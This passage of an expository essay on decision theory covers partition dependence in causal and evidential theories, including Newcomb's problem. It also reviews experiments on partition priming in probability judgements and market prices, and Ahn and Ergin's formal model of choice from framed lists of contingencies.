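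$$(1-p) \times 1{,}000 + p \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000,$$

just as it was with "full" and "empty". *Decision theory and partition dependence* notes that Joyce's own causal theory is invariant in this way, whereas Lewis's version needs someone to specify an adequate partition.

But someone still has to decide what to hold fixed when calculating $P_A$. The choice of partition has become a judgment about what an act can affect, and that judgment may depend on which variables people use to describe causes. This is progress, though, because people can often test causal claims by experiment, which they can't do for the question of whether countries or sovereign states are the right alternatives.

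Experiments would not settle Newcomb's problem, since the two sides agree about what causes what. The evidential side can point out that its formula needs no privileged partition and no notion of cause. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes that Bertrand Russell wanted philosophers to give up that notion altogether. The evidential side can also point out that people who take one box get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000. The causal side replies that the predictor rewarded people for being likely to take one box, and that each person who took one box could have had another $1,000 by taking both. Anyone who could see into the closed box would advise the person choosing to take both, whatever it contained.

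A privileged partition also does not always lead to a decision. Suppose the predictor instead puts $1 million in whichever of two closed boxes the person is expected to leave behind, and the person may take only one. The two dependency hypotheses are that the money is in the left box and that it is in the right one. But someone about to take either box has strong evidence that the money is in the other, so a causal theorist will then think the other box is better. Jeffrey's formula makes the two boxes equally good, at $10,000 each.

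Fusco raises a related difficulty for theories that use the probability of "if I did $A$, then $S$ would be true". *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* shows that after a person conditions on having done $A$, this probability becomes the ordinary conditional probability that evidential theorists use. Causal theorists must therefore explain why a person should act on the credences they have before choosing. No choice of states will settle this, because the question is about time and evidence.

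### What people do with a list

Both Savage's and Jeffrey's formulas start from credences that don't depend on how a question is worded, but people's credences often do. In 2003 the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that next Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. Across three questions of this kind, 49% of the answers to the second type of wording matched the probability obtained by treating every possibility on the longer list as equally likely (1/7 in this example), compared with 19% of the answers to the first.

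Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans online. The table gives median answers, with the yes-or-no wording first and the list wording second.

| Question | Equal shares | 2003 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Sunday be the hottest day? | 1/2; 1/7 | not reported | 24%; 15% |
| Will the hottest day be a weekday? | 1/2; 5/7 | 69%; 71% | 60%; 71% |
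| Will this applicant get a job offer? | 1/2; 1/10 | 40%; 23% | 70%; 50% |
| Will this share rise most of 30? | 1/2; 1/30 | not reported | 10%; 5% |
| Percentage who bet on that share instead of taking a sure payment | 1/2; 1/30 | 23%; 11% | 21%; 24% |

In the weekday question, the equal share is higher for the list wording and people's answers are higher too, so the list wording does not simply lower answers. Wording can matter even when people have evidence, as in the job question, where they had read part of the applicant's reference letter. But the effects in 2025 were mostly weaker than the original ones. Ding and Feldman found no clear difference for the share, and the effect on actual choices disappeared.

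The wording also didn't determine the answers. About a third of those who got the yes-or-no question about Sunday still answered close to 1/7, and only a fifth answered close to 1/2.

Robert Clemen and Fox studied the consequences for professional analysts, who have to decide which events to ask experts about. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, they suggest that people start by giving all the listed events equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. They asked business students at Duke University about the salaries of recent graduates. The students' answers about Harvard's law school depended heavily on how finely the list divided the salary ranges, while their answers about their own programme depended on it much less.

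Imprecise probabilities could in principle avoid the problem, as Walley's model does, but *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people's lower and upper probabilities also depend on the partition.

Economists might expect markets to correct such errors. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues tested this in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), using assets that paid out if a quantity fell in a certain range. In one experiment, they split 192 traders into two groups and the possible values into four ranges. They merged the two lowest ranges for one group and the two highest for the other, so each group traded three assets.

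The Journalist's Resource summary of the study gives the prices of assets on the temperature in Münster. Traders with separate assets paid 0.354 for "20 to 23.9 degrees" and 0.496 for "24 or more", a total of 0.85. Traders with one asset for "20 or more" paid 0.707. On average, the separate assets together cost 0.267 more than the merged one for financial events, 0.229 more for sports and 0.149 more for the weather.

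We can judge the size of these gaps with a model from *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, which treats a judged probability as a mixture of two parts. If $s(E)$ is the support for the event $E$, which adds up properly, and the list has $n$ events, the judged probability is

$$\lambda\,s(E) + \frac{1-\lambda}{n}.$$

The equal-shares part of the price gives two separate assets out of three a total of $2(1-\lambda)/3$ and one merged asset $(1-\lambda)/3$, so the gap is $(1-\lambda)/3$. The average gaps then imply that equal shares had a weight of about 80% in the prices for finance, 69% for sports and 45% for the weather.

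Less controlled data point the same way. In a game lasting several weeks, 456 players bet on basketball and football results. The probabilities they gave to separate ranges added up to more than the probability of the merged range, by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for football. In 153 markets on economic statistics, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, prices predicted the statistics adequately but leaned towards equal probabilities. The researchers also examined 6.3 million starts in horse races from 1992 to 2001, according to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*. Bettors overrated outsiders more when the field was small, as they would if their judgements leaned towards $1/n$.

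The two groups of traders in the laboratory saw different lists only because the researchers had merged different ranges, so at least one group was treating an arbitrary feature of the design as evidence about the weather. One could defend the traders by saying that a list carries information, as Williamson says of vocabularies. This may excuse an individual trader, who had no way to know how the researchers had drawn up the ranges.

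### A model of choice from lists

Ahn and Ergin (2010), in *Framing Contingencies*, built a theory of choice for people who behave in this way. In Savage's theory, two contracts that pay the same in every state are the same act. Ahn and Ergin treat them as different objects if they list the contingencies differently. The person attaches a weight $\nu(E)$ to each event $E$, and when a list mentions the events $E_1, \dots, E_n$, they judge the probability of $E_i$ to be

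$$\frac{\nu(E_i)}{\sum_j \nu(E_j)}.$$

They then calculate expected utility with these probabilities. If the weight of an event always equals the total weight of its parts, the choice of list makes no difference and the theory reduces to Savage's. If every event has the same weight, each of the $n$ items on the list gets probability $1/n$. Jean d'Alembert judged this way when he put the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses at 2/3. He treated "heads first", "tails then heads" and "two tails" as equally likely, although "heads first" covers two of the four equally likely sequences.

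Ahn and Ergin give the example of health insurance. One policy lists "surgery", while another with the same cover lists "laminotomy", an operation on the spine, and "other surgeries". Suppose a buyer reading the first list gives surgery a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 8, so the probability of surgery is 0.2. If the same buyer, reading the second list, gives laminotomy a weight of 1 and other surgeries a weight of 2, with everything else still at 8, the probability of surgery rises to 3/11, or about 0.27. A policy that pays $10,000 for surgery is then worth about $2,730 to the buyer instead of $2,000, so a premium of $2,300 that looks too high on the first list looks cheap on the second.

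Ahn and Ergin assume that people comparing two policies have both lists in mind and judge by the coarsest partition that includes every distinction in either. A buyer who has turned down the first policy might therefore accept it after reading the second, although neither the policy nor the buyer's health has changed.

We can find out which events gain weight when a list mentions them by comparing a person's choices across lists. The person may not have foreseen those events, as with a buyer who has never heard of a laminotomy. But the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found in 1978 that even car mechanics, who surely knew the possible causes of a fault, judged it more likely when the list mentioned those causes separately. The mechanics may have momentarily forgotten some of them. People don't forget that a week has a Monday, though, so the questions about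 Sunday suggest that mentioning a possibility can also raise the probability people assign to it just by drawing their attention to it. Ahn and Ergin concede that it is hard to separate these explanations by looking at choices.
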